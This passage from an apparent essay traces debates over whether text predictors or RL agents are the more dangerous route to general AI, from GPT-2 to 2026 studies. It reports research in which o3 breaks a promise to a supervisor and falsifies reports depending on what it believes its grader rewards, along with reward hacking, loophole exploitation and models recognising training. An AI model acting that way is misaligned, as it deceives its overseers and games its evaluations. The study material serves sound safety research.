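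Ngo was a research engineer with no say in company strategy, and he was recalling events several years later. Hsu offered some support, saying a fairly senior person at Google DeepMind had described the London office to him as sceptical of language models. Public statements from the time might not settle the matter. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on Ngo's post, wrote that the company guided researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when the public asked about it. The commenter blamed middle managers who did not realise that general AI might be near, and said the policy later changed.

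### Why games were easier to study

A safety researcher can give an RL agent a reward that differs slightly from what its designer wants and see whether the agent exploits the difference. For example, a boat-racing program might earn points for hitting targets along the course. If it keeps circling the same targets and never finishes the race, the failure is easy to see and measure.

GPT-2 offered no such comparison. It was trained to match the text, and it did that fairly well. To test whether it was manipulating its readers, a researcher would first have had to decide what manipulation by a text predictor would look like and how to distinguish it from a good imitation of a manipulative author. When Byrnes set his "homework problem" in 2019, nobody had a standard test for this.

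Part of the difficulty was vocabulary. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo recalls that mainstream machine-learning researchers expected to give a system its goals through a reward function. Telling it in plain English what to do "threw a kind of type error", like giving a word to a program that needs a number. Safety researchers who wanted these colleagues to take them seriously had a reason to describe their problems in terms of rewards.

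RL already had many skilled people. Hsu (2019), in *Manifold Episode #16*, introduced John Schulman as a co-leader of OpenAI's RL group who worked on robotics and on agents in virtual games such as Dota. Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and by 2021 he was helping to build a web-browsing version of GPT. He may have kept working on RL in 2019 because he was very good at it, whatever he thought about the dangers of prediction.

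Game-playing agents kept their prestige even after OpenAI released the much larger language model GPT-3 in 2020. In a late 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He described this as progress at the frontier of the "most AGI-ish part" of modern AI. If he still saw game-playing agents that way in 2021, he probably had at least as high an opinion of them before 2020, although one remark in a chat is weak evidence of how he chose his projects.

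### Theory at MIRI

MIRI had a more basic reason for ignoring GPT-2. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI's researchers thought "prosaic AI" was probably impossible to make safe. He used the term for advanced AI that people build with roughly the existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would completely solve this safety problem on paper in advance, and guessed that MIRI's figure was low but above zero.

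To someone who shared MIRI's view, experiments on language models would have looked like research on improving a design that nobody should use. MIRI worked instead on the theory of how any intelligent system reasons and makes decisions. Ngo quotes the question that guided Nate Soares, the institute's director, in 2015: what would people still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler?" Someone guided by that question would tend to study idealised mathematical agents rather than GPT-2.

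One argument from this period also counted against building systems like GPT-2 at all. In February 2019, the month GPT-2 was announced, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published a forum post called "Thoughts on Human Models", which made a case for exploring designs for advanced AI that avoid modelling people. One of their reasons was that human approval is a less independent check on a system's plans if the system already knows what people tend to approve of. They were not writing about language models, but a machine trained on millions of pages of human writing is very far from what they recommended. A reader who accepted their argument might have avoided language models as too dangerous, which is the opposite of the motive implied by the charge of neglect.

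MIRI's earlier lack of interest in language models was not permanent. In November 2021 it started a language-model project, offering prizes for stories annotated with the reasoning behind each step. The stories were meant as training data for models that would show their thoughts.

An interest in theory could also draw people away from language models after they had worked on them. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). He said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on LessWrong that year, that he had left the company largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

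### Too weak to study, or unlikely to improve

Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, said most plainly that language models had not been good enough. It wrote in its first paper that researchers should attack alignment directly unless they had a good excuse, and that they used to have one because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". Ngo quotes this passage with some scorn, pointing out that Anthropic was building such an AI to have something to align.

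The excuse that models were too weak holds better for some kinds of research than for others. GPT-2 was good enough for OpenAI's experiments with human feedback, which exposed problems such as the reversed reward. It was much less useful for testing whether a predictor would plan against its developers, because it made mistakes such as describing fires under water and was probably doing little planning of any kind.

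People also had more reason to ignore GPT-2 for its weakness if they did not expect its successors to be much stronger. Ngo recalls that even after deep learning's early successes, people were slow to believe it would keep improving with scale. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, but never published it. In 2019 Leike gave DeepMind's safety team similar reasons for thinking that general AI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that hardly anyone at the company except Legg was sympathetic. He adds that events have supported Amodei and Leike on the direction of progress but not on the date, since both expected general AI to exist by now.

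Someone who believed in scaling should have found GPT-2 interesting despite its faults, as Amodei did. But Legg and Leike also believed in scaling, and both were working with simulated characters in 2019. People could agree that larger networks would be more intelligent and still disagree about which kind to enlarge.

The timing of later work fits the weakness explanation fairly well. Gopher, the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Anthropic's first paper and MIRI's project all came in 2020 or 2021, and Kenton and colleagues gave GPT-3's performance as one of their reasons for writing. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, just as GPT-2 had, so anyone who thought such training made a system harmless at any size would have had no new reason to worry. The timing can't rule out the harmlessness explanation entirely, because people might have thought that only small predictors were harmless.

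### Did fear of predictors lead people to study them?

If researchers neglected language models because they thought prediction was harmless, those who thought it dangerous should have been more likely to work on them. Seven people left enough of a record for a rough comparison:

| Person | View of predictors or of systems that only answer | Work on language models before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Doubted that any superintelligence could be passively safe (2008) | No |
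| Christiano | Argued that an ideal predictor might contain hostile hypotheses (2016) | Yes, training GPT-2 on human preferences |
| Irving | Imagined hostile aims hidden in a question-answering system (2019) | Yes, in the same experiments |
| Amodei | Thought systems that only give recommendations typically had limited potential for harm (2016) | Yes, in the same experiments and on GPT-2 itself |
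| Schulman | Signed the same statement as Amodei (2016) | No, mainly RL for games and robots |
| Legg | Thought a passive predictor did not seem dangerous in itself (2008) | No, his AGI team trained simulated characters |
| Byrnes | Thought self-supervised learning safer than RL, under strict conditions (2019) | Yes, but only by argument |

Two of the three people who were more worried worked on language models, as did two of the four who were less worried. The difference is in the direction that the harmlessness explanation predicts, but the group is too small for it to mean anything. If we choose the three more worried people at random from the seven, 22 of the 35 possible choices include at least two of the four who worked on language models. Chance alone would therefore give a result at least this favourable to the explanation 63% of the time.

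The result also depends on how we classify Christiano, who in 2016 both signed the statement about recommendation systems and warned about ideal predictors. If we count him as less worried, the difference reverses, because three of the five less worried people worked on language models, compared with one of the two worried people.

The people in the table are not a random sample either. All three who trained GPT-2 worked at OpenAI, where they had access to the model and the engineers who built it. That access may have influenced them more than any theory about prediction, although Schulman also worked there and mostly did other work.

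The table is small, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim about everyone. Amodei worked on GPT-2 despite his remark about recommendation systems, and Byrnes studied predictors partly because of his optimism. Yudkowsky distrusted every kind of oracle and still did not work on language models. Schulman and Legg appear to fit the charge of neglect, but both cases have another explanation that does not depend on their views about prediction.

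### Safety as a reason to build larger models

Ngo's 2026 account complicates the charge further, because he says some safety researchers helped make language models bigger. GPT was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project. According to Ngo, Amodei then pushed OpenAI to scale it up to GPT-2 and later GPT-3, and justified this in large part by saying that stronger models would help alignment research.

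Some evidence for this motive dates from the time. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes, reports that Amodei told her in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on". He wanted it to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He also told her that nobody knew what general AI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same difficulties and practised on those. Irving's slides show that OpenAI's safety division had a subteam devoted to scaling, partly to help predict when general AI might arrive. That is consistent with this motive, although studying how networks scale is not the same as building a bigger one.

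Irving later told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". This makes sense as a research plan, since GPT-2 was too weak to fully test debate or amplification.

Mallaby named Christiano, along with Amodei and Irving, as a supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes Christiano opposed it inside the company. Christiano still used the resulting model in his experiments, so his work on language models doesn't show that he approved of making them larger.

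Safety was probably not Amodei's only motive. Ngo believes that when Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, after Amodei had left, so he did not witness these decisions, and he often qualifies his claims with "my understanding is".

He also openly criticizes the people he describes. He wrote the post to hold alignment researchers accountable for speeding up AI while claiming to make it safer, and he says he deliberately does not treat their stated motives as authoritative. He includes himself in the criticism, admitting that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He has withdrawn at least one accusation, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, after readers pointed him to further evidence.

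Ngo remembers colleagues at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer route to general AI than the company's RL agents, and that speeding up language model development would therefore be good for safety. This belief in the relative safety of predictors led people to work on language models. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because "alignment researchers" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all went on to train their language models with RL from human feedback. He thinks anyone who was really afraid of RL would have been reluctant to pioneer that method.

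The inference is too quick, because a person could consistently think it dangerous to train an agent from scratch with rewards and fairly safe to adjust a finished predictor with a small amount of RL. OpenAI's 2019 experiments included a penalty that kept the adjusted GPT-2 close to the original. The researchers may have been wrong about how safe this was, or may have had other motives as well.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo. He did not dispute the history, and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He defended starting with human feedback before trying debate, arguing that otherwise, if debate had seemed to work, nobody would have known whether the debate or just the human judgements had produced the result. He also agreed that language models were a safer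 kind of AI than the likely alternatives. He asked Ngo for a more careful estimate of the good that alignment research had done, to weigh against the harm of speeding up AI.

Ngo quotes the closest thing to a response from Irving, a statement about leaving industry for the British government's AI Security Institute. Irving said he had hoped the safety benefits of technical work inside AI companies would outweigh the risk of speeding up progress. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

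## What later language models showed about the early claims

When people first argued about predictors, they had almost nothing to test their claims on. That changed in 2020 with GPT-3, a next-word predictor that wrote well enough to play a character convincingly. By late 2026, researchers could also study models that had learned to predict text and then gone through long runs of reinforcement learning.

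### Predictors that play agents

Like Bostrom, Gwern Branwen had warned that a capable enough tool AI might contain dangerous planners. In a later note to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen admitted to having thought this "mostly theoretical" before seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. GPT-3 had learned to do so from a great deal of text by and about people pursuing goals, without being rewarded for acting.

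The note also counts imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning from recorded experience, and cites a method called Decision Transformer. In this method, researchers take records of past games, write the final score at the top of each, and train a network to predict the player's next move. Then they write a high score at the top of a new record and let the network fill in the moves. The most likely continuation is to play as high-scoring players did. The training involves no trial and error, but the trained network chooses moves that tend to lead to a good score. So whether a predictor behaves like an agent depends partly on what people ask it to predict.

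The pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its best-known form in the 2022 essay "Simulators", which compared GPT to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how both a falling rock and a scheming politician behave, but they don't have the politician's goals. Similarly, GPT can produce a character who has goals without having those goals itself. janus described a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The first answer was poor because the most likely continuation of the question was not an especially intelligent one.

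In 2023, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, applied this to the older debate, arguing that GPT was not an agent, a genie or an oracle. It often bungled direct commands, so it wasn't a genie, and it didn't answer questions as well as it could, so it wasn't an oracle. To show that it wasn't an agent either, he imagined asking it to complete a passage from a manuscript held at Oxford. A person who had to predict the text accurately might phone the librarian, but GPT would never do so, even if it could explain how to make the call.

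GPT-3 learned a great deal without the goals that, in 2008, Yudkowsky thought an oracle would need. But his wider doubt was about superintelligence, and no pure predictor has come close to that.

Alexander thought that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was still a simulator but now played only one character, a helpful and honest assistant. He saw two ways this could go wrong. The character might have dangerous goals, such as gaining power so that it could help more people. Or someone might ask for the best way to get paperclips, and the model might work out what a machine obsessed with paperclips would recommend. If the recommendation was a program that created such a machine, a foolish user might run it.

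He expected prediction to stay mechanical and non-agentic in GPT-4, GPT-5 and beyond. That may well be true of models trained only to predict, but companies added more and more reinforcement learning, so their best models can no longer be used to test the claim.

In "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023), Hubinger and colleagues proposed a plan based on the simulator view. People would describe a situation that would produce useful text, such as a careful human researcher writing up a solution, and have the model predict that text. The paper's main concern was that the model might instead predict text written by another AI.

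Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems write 1% of documents. A document by an AI has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a brilliant solution to some hard problem, and a document by a human has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a prompt implies that the document does contain one, the probability that an AI wrote it is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The more impressive the text people ask for, the more likely an accurate predictor is to attribute it to an AI, which might be hostile. Hubinger and colleagues proposed choosing prompts that make a human author more likely. Byrnes had made a similar suggestion in 2019, that people ask only about worlds without general AI. Hubinger and colleagues still thought that predictive models were the safest known way to build AI with roughly human-level abilities, partly because an inner optimiser seemed less likely to arise from such a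 simple training objective.

### A retraction

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once told an audience of newcomers that language models by themselves were just simulators and that the potential danger came from RL. He thought a little fine-tuning would leave them close enough to simulators to be safe. Critics attribute almost exactly this belief to safety writers before 2020, but Gillen adopted it later. When he retracted it, he blamed ideas circulating at the time and his own eagerness to learn from the best technology then available.

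Gillen still thought he had been roughly right about the models of the time, because a system without goals can't have the wrong ones. His mistake was to assume that models able to do research better than people would also lack goals. Such a model would have to choose actions based on where they lead, or it would get stuck at the first unexpected obstacle. Gillen concluded that the amount of reinforcement learning was a poor measure of danger, because any system this capable contains something goal-directed, however its developers trained it.

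One commenter distinguished between a system that pursues the same goal everywhere and one that pursues whatever goal the context supplies, and thought that only the first was obviously dangerous. Gillen doubted that the second kind would last. He argued that a person who drops everything whenever they see ice cream does worse at long projects, notices this and tries to change, and he expected AIs that were competent researchers to be under similar pressure to make their goals consistent. But people already have lasting projects that ice cream interrupts, so the analogy assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

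Gillen also gave up the idea that language models are simulators. The word can mislead because predicting a text accurately can require abilities that its writer didn't have. One example from the discussion involves a hash function, which scrambles text into a short code that is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Suppose a web page prints the code before the original text. Whoever made the page started with the text and did the easy calculation. A model that predicts text from left to right gets the code first, so it has to reverse the calculation to predict the text. If the hash is weak enough, training will reward the model for learning how, even though nobody who wrote such a page ever reversed the hash.

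Another participant replied that with a strong hash, a network would simply learn what kind of text usually follows such codes. That is also true, so experiments with hashes of different strengths could show how far each description fits. The participants reported no such experiments.

### From predictors to agents

In 2023 the dispute between Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute over tool AI still seemed roughly even. Single AI systems were useful for far more things than the defenders of tool AI had expected, but they did very little unless a person prompted them. Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost every kind of task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that companies were still massively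 scaling up reinforcement learning, with coding among the main areas.

Branwen was right that tool AIs would give way to agents, but it is harder to say whether competition was the reason. Branwen's economic argument applies to armies as well as companies. The US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and Branwen saw signs that human approval was becoming a formality. But Branwen expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change.

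The spread of agents since 2023 fits this account, but there are other possible explanations. RL made models better at programming and at long chains of reasoning, so even a company without rivals would have had a reason to use it. This reason is closer to Branwen's other argument, that agents would be more intelligent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that AI researchers have pursued agency for decades because they took human thought as their model. Separating these causes would require evidence such as internal company records, or cases of customers leaving a good tool for a rival's agent.

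Companies trained large predictors first and then used RL to improve them, rather than mainly training agents from scratch with rewards, as DeepMind hoped to do with its simulated animals. This differed somewhat from what Branwen's examples suggested and was much closer to LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction supplies most of the learning, although RL turned out to play a larger part than he expected.

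### Testing whether RL makes a model work for its grader

Many early writers associated the dangers of agents with reinforcement learning (RL). The most direct test of one part of this idea is a 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. It tested whether RL teaches a model to care about its grader, the program that scores its work.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguished reward-seeking from the better-known problem of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat-racing program that circles the same targets is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker reasons about what will score well and acts on it. It might notice that it could cheat on a programming test but write honest code, exactly as the developers wanted, only because it thinks the grader would probably catch the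 cheating.

Because of such cases, watching a model in training can't settle the question. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing. They generated another set in which somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
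2. They trained a copy of the model to predict the words of both sets, about 20 million tokens in all. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how an AI responded.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials, a model that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. If it then followed the grader's preference, it might only have been trying to please its users.

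Most of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The team tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single RL run of OpenAI's model o3, none of which had received safety training. They set up conflicts between two of four sources of preferences: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader over each of the other three more often as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

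The honesty experiment had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

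The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. In the late version, they are 6.7 (0.87/0.13) under one belief and 0.099 (0.09/0.91) under the other, a ratio of about 68.

The late version broke the promise at close to the same 87% rate before it saw any of the fake documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Their biggest effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

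To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it did poorly with the model trained to please users. It also worked on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

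The results are limited to one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. A simpler measure hardly changed between the early and late versions, which both mentioned the grader in about 30% of the transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The documents also needed a lot of adjustment before the method worked. Højmark and colleagues warned that someone who tried it on a new model and found nothing wouldn't know whether there was nothing to find or the method had failed.

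In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on how much RL a model receives or which tasks it is trained on, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo.

Other research supports the narrower claim that RL can teach models unwanted strategies. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models trained in four games built with hidden loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. OpenAI reported that by the end of o3's training run, the model's reasoning about tests and graders had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training. Knowing that it is being trained can help a model score higher in RL, whereas Cohen and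 Hutter had argued that nothing in an imitator's training makes this knowledge useful to it.

RL can also improve alignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models in beneficial traits such as truthfulness and fairness, in realistic situations from health, science and education, and the models' alignment results improved. The danger depends on what the training rewards and what the model learns from those rewards, so Drexler was right that using RL doesn't determine what kind of system it produces.

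### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model can score highly without reasoning about scores. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to examine when reasoning about the grader would spread during training anyway.

In a made-up example, suppose a language model thinks about its grader in one of every 1,000 attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 40% of the time. RL strengthens whatever preceded success, so the model starts to think about its grader more often. But it also learns tricks specific to the task. If it trains on a single task, those tricks will probably raise the success rate of ordinary attempts before thinking about the grader becomes common, and thinking about the grader will then no longer give it an advantage.

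When a language model trains on a hundred different tasks, a trick that works in one may be useless in the next, but working out what the grader checks helps in all of them. Every task reinforces that habit, so it can spread before the separate tricks catch up. In the post's model, a rarer habit can still take over if the training is varied enough, and plotting the variety needed against the habit's rarity on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line.

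This depends on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at ordinary problem-solving doesn't help the attempts that involve thinking about the grader. The habit of thinking about the grader must also carry over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. A commenter noted that general skills such as arithmetic carry over too, so a variety of tasks favours many things besides reward-seeking.

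Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a more formal framework, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It breaks down a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework in several RL pipelines.

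If the prediction holds for the largest models, it weakens one hope from the early debate. Developers need varied training to make a model generally useful, but that variety would also make general strategies, such as pleasing the grader, more rewarding to learn.

### What prediction contributes

RL can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally, and the model's behavior before RL comes from learning to predict text. This makes it hard to attribute all of the danger to RL.

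In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI affects how a language model behaves when it plays an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines, from one dataset. They added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to two others. These documents showed AI systems facing a difficult choice and behaving badly in one dataset and well in the other.

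The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the current model's values. Only some of the scenarios resembled situations in the invented documents. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
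|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The harmful documents made no difference in the other scenarios. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Good examples also helped more than removing all discussion of AI, perhaps because many of them showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

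All the models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples picked the bad option 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text picked it 34% of the time. The model that had seen bad examples ended up safer than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that pessimistic writing about AI makes AI worse. But some of the harm lasted when the team added the bad examples only near the end of the prediction stage.

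In a new kind of self-fulfilling prediction, people's forecasts of how AI will behave become training data for an AI. Training on a fixed dataset protected Byrnes's system from learning to manipulate its readers, but it does not protect against this.

The scenarios measured which of two written options a model picks, not what it would do as an agent with tools. Tice and colleagues also didn't use the kind of RL that o3 received, so nobody knows whether the effect of the good examples would survive it. Geodesic, the research group behind the study, has since used a simple model of RL to examine how much the result depends on the starting point. It describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the language model's existing tendencies get most of the reinforcement. If real runs work like this, the text a model learns from influences which habits RL later strengthens.

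### A predictor designed to stay one

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of the safe predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it.

They did not think ordinary language models were good enough for this. A system that imitates people may pick up the human instinct for self-preservation, which becomes much more dangerous in something that can run many copies of itself. Michael Cohen, who argued alongside Hutter that imitation is probably safe, is a co-author.

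Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would produce theories about what caused the available data, favouring short ones that fit the data well. A neural network called the inference machine would then answer questions using many of these theories, weighted by how probable they are. The chance that the grass is wet if it has rained is fairly easy to estimate, but the chance that it has rained if the grass is wet is much harder, because sprinklers, snow and every other possible cause have to be considered. The inference machine would learn to approximate answers to these harder questions by training on examples generated by the world model.

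A language model trained on a page of lies gets better at writing similar lies. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the page was written, and one explanation is that the writer was lying. It would also consider several theories at once, so it could report uncertainty where a system relying on one theory might be confidently wrong.

Several of the safety measures resemble those proposed in 2019. The training objective would not depend on how the answers affect the world. People could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, much as Armstrong and Byrnes had suggested.

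Bengio and his colleagues wanted to use Scientist AI to speed up science, help build safer superintelligent AI and check agents' actions. Suppose the highest acceptable probability of harm from an action is 1%. If Scientist AI estimates the risk at 0.4% but gives an upper estimate of 2%, a cautious check would block the action.

The plan's training objective has a single best solution, which is the correct probability, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. But the system is guaranteed to reach that solution only with unlimited computing power. The paper compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. A real system could miss the theory under which an action is disastrous, and its stated uncertainty might then not reflect the danger. Bengio and his colleagues suggest giving it every theory that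 human scientists have already proposed, but this would help least with new dangers.

Other objections carry over from the older debates:

- **Hidden agents.** Finding good theories takes a powerful search, and Yudkowsky and Gillen both thought a powerful enough search would be hard to keep free of goals. The paper replies that theories with hidden agendas need extra computation that doesn't help to explain the data, so the system would give them little weight. This is close to the argument that slow programs would lose out under a practical version of the universal prior, and that dispute is still open.
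- **Wrong forecasts.** A prediction about a world without the system can be badly wrong in the world that contains it, as in the example of the bank run.
- **Misuse.** Someone could still turn the system into an agent with something like Tallinn's "master" program.

The Scientist AI paper proposes a research plan but reports no working system, so its central claim is still untested. Language models have shown that a predictor can be very useful without obviously having goals, at least up to GPT-3 and its early successors. They have not shown that a predictor could match the best agents at research, which Scientist AI would need to do to replace them. Using Scientist AI as a check on agents requires less, because companies could keep selling agents and would only have to accept that some of the agents' actions get blocked.
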